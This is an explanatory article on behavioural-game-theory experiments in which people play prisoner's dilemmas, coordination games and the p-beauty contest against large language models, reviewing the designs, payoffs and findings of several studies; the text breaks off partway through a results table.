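# How people and large language models cooperate in simultaneous-choice games

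## Simultaneous-choice games and how an LLM is made to play one

In a simultaneous-choice game, every player chooses before learning what the others chose. Economists and psychologists have used short games of this kind for decades to study when people help one another even though it leaves them worse off, and when they manage to coordinate their choices. More recently, researchers have had large language models (LLMs) play these games. An LLM is a model trained on text that responds to written prompts. In these experiments, researchers use the prompt to explain the rules and ask for a choice. The other player may be a second LLM, a simple computer program or a person playing for money.

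Companies already use LLM chatbots as negotiation counterparts, financial advisers and customer-service representatives, as Anwar and Georgalos (2026) point out in *Playing Against the Machine*. In such dealings, one side often has to commit before seeing what the other will do. A two-button game keeps that feature but leaves out almost everything else about dealings outside the laboratory, so its cooperation rates should not be used to forecast how a purchasing negotiation will go. But the game lets researchers observe what people do when money depends on it, whereas a survey would show only what they think of AI. Researchers can also replace a human partner with a machine while keeping the rules and payoffs the same.

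Cooperative AI is the branch of AI research that studies how AI systems can help machines, people or a mixture of the two reach outcomes that all of them prefer. Experiments with people and LLMs belong to the mixed case. Their methods come from behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games and compares this with what a perfectly rational and selfish player would do. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) proposed using the same methods to study LLMs. They link the proposal to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because developers train LLMs to be benevolent assistants and a game can show whether a model is also a tolerable partner when its interests differ from someone else's.

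### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Akata and colleagues used the following points, with Player 1's points first in each cell.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 8 points for cooperating and 10 for defecting. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 0 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Defecting earns more points either way, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the others do, and sometimes better. Player 2 has the same payoffs. If both defect, each gets 5 points, and a player who switched to cooperating alone would get 0. Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing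 only their own, and it is the only one in this game. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 8 points each, but either could then get 10 by defecting alone.

Cooperation means choosing the action that serves the players jointly even though another action would earn the chooser more. In this matrix, cooperating with a partner who cooperates lowers the chooser's score by 2 points and raises the partner's by 8. If the partner defects, cooperating lowers the chooser's score by 5 and raises the partner's by 5, so the pair's total stays the same. Defecting always earns the chooser more, so a purely selfish player doesn't need to predict what the partner will do. But for someone willing to give up a few points for the joint good, it matters a great deal what they expect an LLM to choose.

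A game is simultaneous if each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if they choose at different times. In the six-round game behind *Words or Deeds?* (2026), which concerns how LLMs predict people's decisions, the AI agent decides first in every round, but the game still counts as simultaneous because the human player cannot see its choice. The game is a borderline case of a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points, mutual defection earns each 0, and when only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is only weakly dominant because a player whose partner defects gets 0 either way, so a participant who feels sure of being betrayed loses nothing by cooperating. The temptation to defect can therefore differ between experiments that are both called prisoner's dilemmas.

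### Five other games

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 LLMs through 38 games, including a stag hunt. Two players who both hunt the stag get 4 each, and two who both hunt hares get 2 each. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. When both hunt the stag, neither has a reason to switch to hares, because switching would lower their payoff from 4 to 3. But hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff only for a player who thinks the partner will do the same with a probability above two thirds.

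In the battle of the sexes (a name Akata and colleagues call archaic), two players want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. If both go to football, one gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If both go to ballet, the payoffs are reversed, and if they go separately, both get nothing. Going together to either event is an equilibrium. Over several evenings, the players can alternate between the two events and average 8.5 points each.

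In a pure coordination game, even that conflict disappears. For example, two players might each get 1 point if they name the same meeting place and 0 if they don't. Because every match is worth the same, the payoffs don't help them choose, and they have to look for an option that stands out to both, called a focal point.

The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. In one of Affonso's versions, four players hold 10 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot, and each token in the pot pays every player 0.5. A contributed token thus costs its owner half a token and creates two in all. If everyone gives everything, each player ends with 20; if nobody gives, each keeps 10; and a lone holdout among three full contributors walks away with 25. Zero is the dominant contribution. (Affonso describes the pot as multiplied by 0.5 and then split four ways, which would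 make every contribution a loss to the group. The usual reading, 0.5 to each player, is the only one that fits the paper's own statement that full contribution is best for everyone together.)

In the p-beauty contest, every player names a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction p of the average wins a prize. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) used three players, a p of two thirds and a prize of £3, split between players who tied. If all three name 60, the target is 40, and each would have done better with a lower number. The same holds for every common number above zero, and in the Nash equilibrium everyone names 0.

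Guessing zero is weakly dominant in this contest when there are two players, because the target always lies below the midpoint of the two guesses and so is nearer to the lower one. This no longer holds with three players. If the other two guess 30 and 60, a player who guesses 0 brings the target to 20 and loses to the player who guessed 30. A player can still reach zero by elimination. The target can never exceed 67, so no one should guess higher. If no one does, the target cannot exceed 44, and the same reasoning continues down to zero. But this works only if the others go through the same steps, and most people stop after a few, a habit that economists describe with level-k models. A choice in the three-player contest therefore partly reveals what the player thinks of the opponents, which is why Barak and Costa-Gomes picked it.

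### Why cooperating, coordinating and playing the equilibrium differ

Everyday speech and some descriptions of LLM behaviour do not distinguish between these three. Coordination means choosing actions that fit together in a game where players benefit from matching and nobody gains by deviating from a match. Two hunters who both chase hares have coordinated on an equilibrium, but they get half of what they could have had. In the battle of the sexes, a player who gives way by following the partner to football has also coordinated. It would be odd to call this cooperation in the strict sense, because giving way yields a payoff of 7 and holding out yields 0.

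In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player who cooperates departs from the equilibrium. In the beauty contest, the three players receive £3 between them whatever they do, so they cannot cooperate to raise their joint earnings. A player who names 0 may be playing the equilibrium or hoping for a tie, but is not cooperating in this sense.

The distinction affects how one reads a reported score. Akata and colleagues rate models by the points each model earns as a share of the most it could have earned, so a model that always defects can score well in the prisoner's dilemma. Affonso's main measure for the same game is the share of rounds in which the model cooperates, which puts that model near the bottom. Anwar and Georgalos report both how often the human participant cooperates and how often both players cooperate in the same round, and the second rate can never be higher than the first.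 Affonso's "coordination" category includes matching pennies, in which one player wins when the choices match and the other wins when they differ. The label doesn't fit this game, because the players have no common interest in matching.

### One round, ten rounds, or until chance ends the game

In a one-shot game, a player plays once with a partner. In a repeated game, the same two players play several rounds and see the result of each round before the next, so they can respond to earlier choices. The most important strategies here are tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, and grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner first defects and then always defects.

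Tit-for-tat and grim trigger make the same moves as long as the partner cooperates, so a researcher can tell them apart only when the partner defects. Akata and colleagues therefore built a program that defects in the first round and cooperates in every round after it. Tit-for-tat defects once in response, in round two, and cooperates again from round three, while grim trigger defects in every round from the second onward.

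Whether the players know when the game will end makes a large difference in theory. In a finitely repeated game, such as the ten rounds that Akata and colleagues announced to their participants, a selfish player treats the last round as a one-shot game and defects, because no round follows it. Both players can foresee this, so cooperating in round nine cannot earn a reward in round ten, and a selfish player defects in round nine too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Real people often ignore it and cooperate for much of a finite game.

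An indefinitely repeated game has no known last round. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment each game continued after every round with a probability of 0.8, which gives an expected length of five rounds. Mutual cooperation paid 30 points each and mutual defection 17 each, and a lone defector got 37 while the partner got 0. Consider a selfish player facing grim trigger. Steady cooperation earns 30 a round, or 150 over the expected five rounds. Defecting at once earns 37 and then at most 17 in each of the four further rounds to be expected, 105 in all. For a general continuation probability δ, cooperating is worthwhile when

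30 / (1 − δ) ≥ 37 + 17δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (37 − 30) / (37 − 17) = 0.35. At 0.8 the experiment sits well above the threshold. (The matrix with 8, 10 and 5 would have a threshold of 0.4 if its rounds had no fixed end.) Mutual defection remains an equilibrium as well, though. Repetition makes cooperation possible for selfish players without ensuring it, and a pair that wants to get there faces something like the stag hunt: each must trust that the other is going for the larger prize.

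When a game is repeated, constant cooperation may also not be what earns the players the most jointly. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Affonso labels harsh, each player earns 3 if both cooperate, but if only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the other earns nothing. Two players who took turns defecting would average 3.5 each per round, more than they would earn by always cooperating. So a low cooperation rate in that game does not by itself mean the players are on bad terms.

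### How a model makes a move

An LLM has no record of earlier rounds unless someone supplies it, so experimenters put the whole game into text. Akata and colleagues describe the payoff matrix in sentences, list what both players chose and scored in each round so far, and then ask for the next choice. The program takes the reply as the model's move, adds both players' moves to the list, and sends the longer prompt for the next round. Affonso adopted the same three-part structure of rules, history and query. Experimenters can also leave out the history so that the model has no record of earlier play. Anwar and Georgalos did this at the start of each of their seven games, so that participants in effect had a new partner each time. They also did not tell the model how many games there would be.

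The names and order of the options can affect a model's choice. Akata and colleagues named the options F and J because words like "cooperate" imply approval. Affonso drew at random from six such pairs of letters and shuffled the order in which the options appeared. When Akata and colleagues tried several smaller open models, these picked the first option more than 95% of the time, so the researchers left them out of the main experiments. A model that chooses by position can produce a plausible cooperation rate without responding to the game.

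Studies also differ in how they obtain a move from the model. Akata and colleagues allowed a single token, a unit of text such as a letter or short word, and took whichever of the two permitted letters the model rated more probable. They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. Affonso set it to 1, so that the same prompt could yield different moves on different trials, and let the models write out their reasoning before choosing. Anwar and Georgalos used one fixed version of GPT-5.2, a model that reasons before it answers, at a medium setting. A 2023 model limited to one token and a 2025 model that reasons first may choose differently because the models differ or because only one could reason before answering, and a comparison across papers cannot show which explanation is right.

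A prompt of this sort can also ask for a prediction instead of a move. *Words or Deeds?* gives an LLM the record of a game between a person and an AI agent, in some conditions along with their conversation, and asks it what the person will choose next. The LLM is only observing the game, so its accuracy doesn't measure whether it would cooperate.

In experiments with human participants, the model's choice can be collected in advance or made live. Barak and Costa-Gomes asked ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 to play the beauty contest in February 2024, recorded one number from each, and in April matched those two numbers with the guesses of 72 students. This is sound for a one-shot game without conversation, since the model has nothing to react to. Repeated play requires live answers, which complicate the experiment. To allow for server delays, Anwar and Georgalos gave people who chatted with the AI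 before every round 120 seconds each time, compared with 40 seconds for people who chatted with another person. Free software now handles much of the engineering. In 2025, Grossmann, Engel and Ockenfels published a toolkit that connects LLMs to oTree, a program that many economists use to run experiments.

### What experimenters have to settle

If points are worth nothing, a participant can be generous without giving anything up, so economists pay people according to how they play. Akata and colleagues paid a cent per point on top of a £3 fee, so defecting on a cooperative partner gained a participant 2 cents. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, the same defection earned 7 extra points at 8 pence each, or 56 pence, but only one of the seven games counted for payment, which reduced the expected gain to 8 pence. These gains are small, and the findings may not carry over to decisions with much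 higher stakes.

A harder problem is that an LLM has no use for its winnings. Barak and Costa-Gomes mentioned the £3 prize in the models' prompt, but a model that wins £3 is no better off. If no person collects the machine's points, a participant who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma gives up 2 points so that 8 points can go to nobody, and one who defects harms no one. Defecting in that case does not show that the participant is uncooperative by temperament or dislikes machines. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans* describes a project in which von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis found that people cared markedly more about a machine partner's payoff when they knew that a human would receive it. When the researchers did not say who would receive the payoff, people tended to believe whatever favoured themselves, so leaving this unsaid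 already pushes people towards defecting. The problem is less serious in repeated games, where cooperating can also benefit a selfish player.

Researchers must also decide whether to tell participants the truth about their partner. Anwar and Georgalos told people who played the AI that it was a chatbot running on an LLM. Akata and colleagues told their 195 participants that they might face a human or an artificial agent, when in fact all of them faced GPT-4, and explained this afterwards. Leaving participants unsure weakens the effect of the label, so their choices depend more on how the model plays. But those choices also depend on whether they guess that the partner is human, which is why Akata and colleagues asked for the guess after each game. Barak and Costa-Gomes named ChatGPT and Claude as the opponents, but their wording was slightly awkward. The instructions kept the sentence about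 two other anonymous participants from the session and then asked readers to "further suppose" that these were language models. Some students may have taken that as a fact and others as a thought experiment.

"AI" in the instructions does not always mean an LLM. In *A taxonomy of AI experiments*, Alekseev and Strobel (2026) classify experiments by whether the AI was built solely for the study. Conceptual experiments mention an AI but do not use one. Stylized experiments use a program written for the study, which may be as simple as a scripted bot, a computer player that follows a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat. Quasi-natural experiments bring a commercial system into the laboratory, as Akata and colleagues and Anwar and Georgalos did with OpenAI's models. Natural experiments observe such a system where people ordinarily use it.

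With a scripted bot, the researcher knows the rule it follows, and every participant faces the same one. An LLM's rule is not known beforehand, so Anwar and Georgalos had to estimate the model's strategy from its choices after the sessions. But a bot that always repeats the partner's last move may not resemble any product people use. Alekseev and Strobel cite a review by Chugunova and Sele, who found that in many experiments the details of the machine mattered less to people than the mere idea of dealing with one. If so, older studies with bots are still useful evidence of how people respond to the label "AI", at least before the first move. They are weaker evidence about longer games, in which people can watch what the partner does and change their minds.

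## What people expect an LLM to choose in a guessing game

People who play an LLM for the first time have to rely on what they expect it to do. Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play a three-player beauty contest, first against other students and then against two LLMs. On average, the students named lower numbers against the LLMs, and more of them named zero, the equilibrium choice. Most of those who named zero explained that they expected the models to reason their way to it. But several wrote that they expected the models to cooperate, which is puzzling because the prize is fixed, so cooperating can't increase the players' total winnings.

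### Levels of reasoning

The contest gets its name from John Maynard Keynes. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) describes the competition he imagined, in which people vote for the six prettiest of 100 faces and the winner is whoever comes closest to the overall vote. A naive entrant votes for their own favourites, a shrewder one votes for the faces that others will like, and an even shrewder one votes for the faces that others will expect others to like. Keynes argued that investors often try to anticipate one another in the same way instead of judging what an asset is worth.

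Level-k models turn these layers into numbers. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponents and picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and names two thirds of 50, about 33. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and names 22, and a level-3 player names 15. In Nagel's classic experiment of 1995, which Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, use as a benchmark, students averaged 37 and nobody named zero. (In a group as small as three, a player's own number shifts the average noticeably. If the other two average 50, the number that lands exactly on the target is about 29, not 33.)

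Iterated elimination also leads to zero. Barak and Costa-Gomes count 11 steps when the target is two thirds of the average and 7 when it is half. A player who can do all 11 still has to judge how many steps the opponents will take. People can draw on a lifetime of experience to judge human opponents, but few had comparable experience with LLMs in early 2024.

With two players, no such judgement is needed, because zero is dominant. With three, whether zero wins depends on how far apart the opponents are. Suppose they name a and b, where a is the lower, and the third player names zero. The target is then 2(a + b)/9, and zero wins if the target is less than half of a, which simplifies to

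b < 1.25a.

Zero therefore beats 40 and 49, but it loses to 40 when the other opponent names 51. It is a good choice if the two opponents will name similar numbers, but a poor one if their numbers will be far apart.

### The same students against people and against LLMs

Barak and Costa-Gomes ran four sessions of 18 students each in a university laboratory in April 2024. They avoided economics students and recruited mainly from quantitative subjects, and only five of the 72 had come across the contest or something like it before. Each student first played a series of contests in random order against others in the room, including two-player games and the three-player game with a target of two thirds of the average and a £3 prize. The students then predicted what the other 17 people in their session had chosen by distributing 17 tokens over ranges of numbers. After that, they played the three-player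 game against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. They saw no results until the end, so they couldn't learn from wins and losses.

The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the LLMs. A test comparing each student's two choices gave a p-value of 0.004 (this p is unrelated to the fraction in the contest). If the type of opponent made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about four of every thousand such experiments.

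Individual students reacted differently. Half chose a lower number against the LLMs than against people, by 18 points on average. More than a third chose a higher number, by 7 points on average, and the rest chose the same number both times. Much of the overall gap comes from zeros, which three students (4.2%) chose against people and 11 (15.3%) chose against the LLMs. Without the zeros, the averages are 30.5 against people and 27.2 against the LLMs.

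Barak and Costa-Gomes also asked whether the more able strategists accounted for the change, and they set a demanding test of strategic ability. A student had to name zero in at least one two-player contest, which 16 did. To rule out lucky guesses, the student also had to find the winning number in a nine-player contest in which the computer displayed the other eight numbers. All 16 managed this, as did most of the other students. Finally, the student's choice in one of the two-player games could not be higher than the lowest number they had predicted anyone would name. Four of the 16 failed this condition, leaving 12, or 16.7% of the sample. By the researchers' count, these 12 made 36.4% of the zero choices against the LLMs.

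After the LLM game, the researchers asked everyone to explain their choice in their own words. Of the 11 students who had named zero, six referred to the models' ability to reason, saying for example that the models would know similar tasks or would work through the steps. Four referred to cooperation, expecting the models to name zero because the three players would then share the prize.

### Both LLMs chose 50

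When Barak and Costa-Gomes put the game to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 in February 2024, both models named 50, so anyone who expected them to name zero was far off. Neither took even the single step from 50 to 33. Claude correctly wrote that the target could not exceed 67, and that it would be at most 44 if Claude itself named 0, but then chose 50 as a compromise between too high and too low. ChatGPT likened the contest to the "centipede game", a different game in which two players take turns, and recommended a number near the middle.

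The table below shows how a student's winnings depended on the two models' numbers. The right-hand column covers the case that many of those who chose zero had in mind.

| The student names | Both LLMs name 50 | Both LLMs name 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £3 | £1 |
| 23 | £3 | nothing |
| 49 | £3 | nothing |
| 50 | £1 | nothing |
| 51 or more | nothing | nothing |

When two opponents name the same number, any lower number wins outright, because the target always lies below the halfway point between the two numbers. If both models name 50 and a student names 49, the average is 49.7 and the target is 33.1, which is closer to 49 than to 50. If the student names 0, the average is 33.3 and the target is 22.2, which is 22.2 away from 0 and 27.8 away from 50. If both models had named 0, only a student who also named 0 would have earned anything.

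The mistaken belief therefore cost the students nothing. A student who expected two zeros and one who expected two 50s could both name zero, and both collected £3. Zero is at least as good as any alternative in both cases, as it would be for any other number the two models might agree on. So a student who expected ChatGPT and Claude to give the same answer, without knowing which, should also have named zero. This makes it hard to infer from a zero alone that the student expected equilibrium play, so that inference depends heavily on the written explanations.

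The four students may have meant that cooperation would produce a three-way tie, giving each player a certain £1 instead of a chance at the whole £3 prize. A tie would not increase the prize, and evenly matched players would expect the same amount either way, but someone who dislikes risk would prefer the certain pound. Barak and Costa-Gomes point out that any shared number would produce this tie. But if all three players agreed on 25, one who switched to 24 would take the whole prize, whereas nobody can gain by abandoning an agreement on zero. The students' idea is closer to coordination than to cooperation, since sticking to zero requires no sacrifice.

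One student expected the LLMs to cooperate at least with each other. If two players both name zero, they cannot be beaten, and the third player receives £1 for also naming zero or nothing for naming any other number. Zero was therefore the safe choice for a student who suspected the two LLMs of playing as a team.

### How well the result holds up

The biggest weakness is the order of the tasks. Every student played the LLMs after playing all the contests against people, and people may choose lower numbers each time they think about the same puzzle, whoever the opponent is. In one session, the human version of the game was the first contest, so its students had the most opportunity to learn this way. When Barak and Costa-Gomes excluded that session, the gap between the averages fell from 6 points to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.153). Dropping a quarter of the students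 makes any effect harder to detect, but the gap itself also shrank. These figures imply a gap of roughly 12 points in the excluded session, about three times as large as in the others.

The rise in zeros holds up somewhat better. In the remaining three sessions, 5.6% of students named zero against people and 16.7% against LLMs (p = 0.066). The experiment had no group that played the LLMs first or played people twice, so it cannot separate the effect of the opponent from the effect of practice. It seems likely that some students chose lower numbers because they were facing LLMs, but 6 points is probably an overestimate of the effect.

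The claim about the most able students is less secure. Barak and Costa-Gomes identify 12 such students but then compare a group of 17 with the remaining 55. They may have used the wrong group, since 17 is also the number of students who passed the check on their own predictions, whether or not they met the other two requirements. They report that 35.7% of the able students named zero against LLMs, but no whole number of people out of 12 or 17 gives that percentage. The able students account for four of the 11 zeros by one count, but six by the breakdown of written explanations. Even taken at face value, the comparison has a p-value of 0.066. The test that leaves out students who named zero in either game drops 20 people, although at most 14 can have done so. Barak and Costa-Gomes have posted no revision since May 2025.

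The cooperation finding is based on four unpaid answers to an open question. It is a useful lead, especially because the researchers had not expected it, but it cannot show how common the belief is. Students also explained their choices after making them, so a student who chose zero on a hunch could have come up with the reason later.

In a different game, people barely reacted to LLM opponents. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) describes three tournaments of Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states and the one who makes more trips to a state wins it. More than 200 volunteers sent in strategies. One tournament had only human entries, another added a few LLM entries, and the last had as many LLM entries as human ones. The volunteers hardly changed their strategies between tournaments, and people took the top ten places in all three.

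This may have as much to do with the design as with beliefs about LLMs. The volunteers entered all three tournaments by the same deadline and competed mainly for signed popular-science books, so many may not have bothered to devise three strategies. How to respond to a more capable opponent is also much less obvious in Blotto than in the beauty contest, where someone who thinks the others will reason further knows to go lower. Blotto has no equilibrium in which players stick to one fixed division of their trips, so a player with the same belief has no such clear way to adjust. The two studies can both be right if people change their play against an LLM only when they can see which way to change it.

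### How newer LLMs play the contest

A student who names zero today may be predicting an LLM's choice better than one who did so in 2024. Alekseenko and colleagues tested the guessing game on five models released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. They recreated 16 situations from earlier experiments with people and collected 50 answers from each model in each situation. The prompt described hypothetical opponents, and each model chose a number and gave its reasons.

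The following averages all come from games where the target was two thirds of the average. The cognitive reflection test is a short set of puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer.

| | 18 players, students | 24 players, low reflection scores | 24 players, high reflection scores | 2 players, first-year students | 2 players, conference audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original experiments | 37 | – | – | 36 | 22 |
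| GPT-4o mini | 22 | 24 | 19 | 24 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 30 | 9 | 26 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 28 | 8 | 22 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 25 | 0.4 | 23 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 23 | 0.5 | 19 | 0.9 |

When the prompt described the opponents as 18 students, every model guessed well below the average of the people in Nagel's experiment. All five also guessed lower when the prompt described the other players as better at reasoning. Some dropped a lot, with Gemini's average falling from 25 to 0.4. The models' answers moved in the expected direction, since people with high reflection scores in the original study also chose lower numbers than people with low scores.

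It is less clear that the models were adjusting to their opponents. The prompt described each model as belonging to the same group as the other players and having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. A model told that everyone, itself included, scored poorly might name 25 because it predicts high numbers from the others or because it is imitating a poor reasoner. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the descriptions of the player and its opponents always changed together.

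In the two-player games, zero is the dominant choice whoever the opponent is, yet all five models chose lower numbers against a conference audience than against first-year students. Llama averaged 0.9 against the conference audience, which is close to the correct answer, but 19 against the students. A model that had recognised the dominant choice would have chosen zero both times. People often miss it too. In the original experiment, only 10% of the undergraduates and 37% of the conference audience chose zero.

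A number closer to the equilibrium of zero doesn't necessarily win, although Alekseenko and colleagues call the models more sophisticated than people because their numbers are closer to it. In the two-thirds contest, if 18 people average 37, the target is about 24. The two GPT models, at 22, would have come close, and Llama, at 3, would have been far off. When the target was half the average, people in the original experiment averaged 27, so the best number was 13 or 14, and Claude's average of 13 was the closest. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests that includes the two-thirds contest, can measure directly how well models choose against people. Models play against recorded choices of real people, so they have to judge how far people actually reason.

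Alekseenko and colleagues also tried a three-player game with a target of 0.7 times the average, close to the one the Edinburgh students played. With opponents in a neutral mood, Gemini averaged 0.04 and Llama 0.02, while Claude averaged 10 and GPT-4o 23. Zero would have been a good choice for a person facing Gemini and Llama, but it loses to the 10 when the opponents choose 10 and 23. So a person who knows only that the opponents are "advanced language models" doesn't know enough to choose well.

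The wording of the prompt also affects the models' choices. When the researchers rephrased the instructions with synonyms, Gemini stayed below 1 in that three-player game, but Llama's average jumped from 0.02 to 13. GPT-4o mini's average in the 18-player game rose from 22 to 34, and it no longer adjusted to players with high reflection scores. Most results kept the same direction after the rewording, but the exact numbers in the table depend on the prompt as well as the model.

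Whether an LLM reasons more deeply than people in this game depends on the model, and size explains part of the difference between models. In a further comparison of Llama models in the 18-player game, the smallest, with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), averaged 53. A model with 70 billion averaged 34, and one with 405 billion averaged 18. This may help to explain why *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports, contrary to the main finding, that LLM agents reason less deeply than people, at levels 0 to 1.

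In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, independent researcher Teo (2026) compared models from one family, Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo ran 360 combinations of model size and settings such as temperature, and concludes that an LLM behaves like a player stuck at one level, which depends on the model's size. People in a group stop at different levels, so their answers vary. A higher temperature can scatter a model's answers around its usual one, so the spread may look human even though it doesn't come from the reasoning that produces the spread in people.

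The claim that a model is "stuck at one level" is hard to reconcile with a model whose average guess moves from 0.4 to 25 when the description of the players changes. Teo varied the tone of the instructions (neutral, cooperative or competitive) but not who the opponents were. A model's level may stay fixed for a given kind of prompt but change when the prompt describes different players. The Qwen models are also probably smaller than most of the commercial ones.

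*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, an earlier draft by Teo (2026), proposes that models guess low because they have seen the solutions of famous games in their training text and reproduce them without working anything out. If Llama had been recognising a familiar puzzle, that would explain its jump from 0.02 to 13 after a change of synonyms. The two-player results count against the simplest form of this idea, because the published literature also shows that zero is dominant in that game, yet none of the five models used that fact consistently. Six of the Edinburgh students had similarly expected the LLMs to reason their way to zero, some because they thought the models would be familiar with such tasks.

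### How well people predict an AI's choices

Barak and Costa-Gomes asked students to predict one another's numbers, but used the students' choices and explanations to infer what numbers they expected from the LLMs. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked for predictions of an AI's choices directly in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. In January 2025 they recruited 300 people in the United States online through Prolific. The participants first made their own choices in nine economic problems, including a two-thirds contest in which the winner of each 100-person session received $5. They then read the instructions given to an AI chatbot for acting on a user's behalf, and predicted its average choice in each problem. They earned an extra 10 cents for a prediction within 10% of the average. The chatbot was GPT-4o, though the participants did not know this.

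In the guessing contest, the participants' own numbers averaged 50.7. They predicted an average of 48.6 for the chatbot, and GPT-4o's actual average was 24.1. He and colleagues measure how far a prediction has moved from typical human behaviour towards what the AI really does:

score = |prediction − human average| / (|prediction − human average| + |prediction − AI average|).

A score of 0 means people predicted the AI would choose exactly as people do, and a score of 1 means they predicted its choice perfectly. In the contest, the score was 2.1 / (2.1 + 24.4), or 0.08, the lowest of the nine problems; the highest was 0.20. In the prisoner's dilemma, participants expected the AI to cooperate 51% of the time, but it cooperated 10% of the time.

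People predict other people's choices much more accurately than an LLM's. In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the study with 300 new participants, who predicted the choices of other participants instead of a chatbot's. In the guessing contest, they predicted an average of 48.5, and the actual average was 49.3. The earlier group had made almost the same forecast for GPT-4o, but it was off by half.

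This is hard to reconcile with the Edinburgh results, where some students clearly expected LLMs to play differently from people. But the two groups approached the game very differently. The Prolific participants' average of 50.7 is about what random guessing would produce, so many of them probably did not work through even one step of reasoning for themselves, let alone for a chatbot. The students averaged 29 against people and had already played several versions of the game before they faced LLMs. Most of the change in the students' choices came from a minority, and a similar minority in the Prolific sample would be hard to detect from an average. It may be that only people who know the equilibrium, or can work it out, expect an LLM to play it.

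He and colleagues also found that people's predictions leaned towards their own choices, which the researchers call self-projection. In the contest, a participant whose own number was 10 points higher than someone else's predicted a number about 4 points higher for the chatbot. This is imperfect evidence of self-projection, because a person's own number already depends on what they expect others to name, and someone who expects high numbers from people may expect them from a chatbot too. A problem about giving money away avoids this difficulty. Participants predicted how much of 200 tokens the chatbot would give to a stranger, without having answered that question for themselves. Those who had been generous in similar problems predicted that the chatbot would give more.

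People who used AI tools at least two days a week predicted GPT-4o's choices no more accurately than people who used them less, and people who paid for a subscription did no better than those who didn't. The 11% of participants who copied text from the page made more accurate predictions, possibly because some of them asked a chatbot for help. Everyday use may have taught the others little about how a model plays, because few people ask a chatbot to choose a number in a contest.

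How accurate people's predictions seem depends on the model they are compared with. He and colleagues used GPT-4o as the benchmark but also compared the predictions with three other models' choices, and people came closer to the smaller models' choices than to the larger ones'. A prediction of 48.6 would have been very accurate if the benchmark had been the answers that ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 gave in February 2024, and the students who expected zero would have been wrong.

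## Whether people cooperate less with a machine in one-shot dilemmas

In a guessing game, a player who knows what the opponents will choose knows what to choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone who expects a machine to cooperate must still decide whether to cooperate as well or defect for the larger payoff. The machine penalty is the amount by which people cooperate less with a machine than with a person in the same game. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues define it in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* by what people assume about the partner, so a label in the instructions can be enough to produce it.

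In most of the one-shot experiments, people expected the machine to cooperate about as often as a person would, but some of them still defected against it. Expecting machines to be selfish therefore does not seem to explain these defections.

### Equal expectations, less cooperation

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, asked people for a prediction as well as a choice. They ran nine experiments with five games on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each participant played one game once, either with an anonymous person or with what the instructions called an AI agent. Points in the first four games were worth 2 cents each.

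The agent was a scripted bot that cooperated in each game as often as people had cooperated with each other. The researchers told participants that developers were designing the AI to reason similarly to humans. Participants therefore had no reason to expect it to behave differently from a human partner.

Three of the first four games were simultaneous. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected, while a lone defector got 100 and the partner 0. Chicken differed only in that a lone defector's partner got 20 and both players got 0 if both defected. In the stag hunt, each player got 100 if both cooperated, a lone cooperator got 0, and a defector got 50 whatever the other player did. The fourth game, Trust, was sequential. The first player could end it with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 for themselves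 with 0 for the first player.

In the table, each cell gives the figure for a human partner and then the figure for the AI.

| | Expected the partner to cooperate | Cooperated | Cooperated, among those who expected cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% / 55% | 74% / 78% | 91% / 86% |
| Trust, second player | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% | 80% / 35% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% | 71% / 54% |
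| Chicken | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% | 73% / 57% |
| Stag hunt | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% | 98% / 91% |

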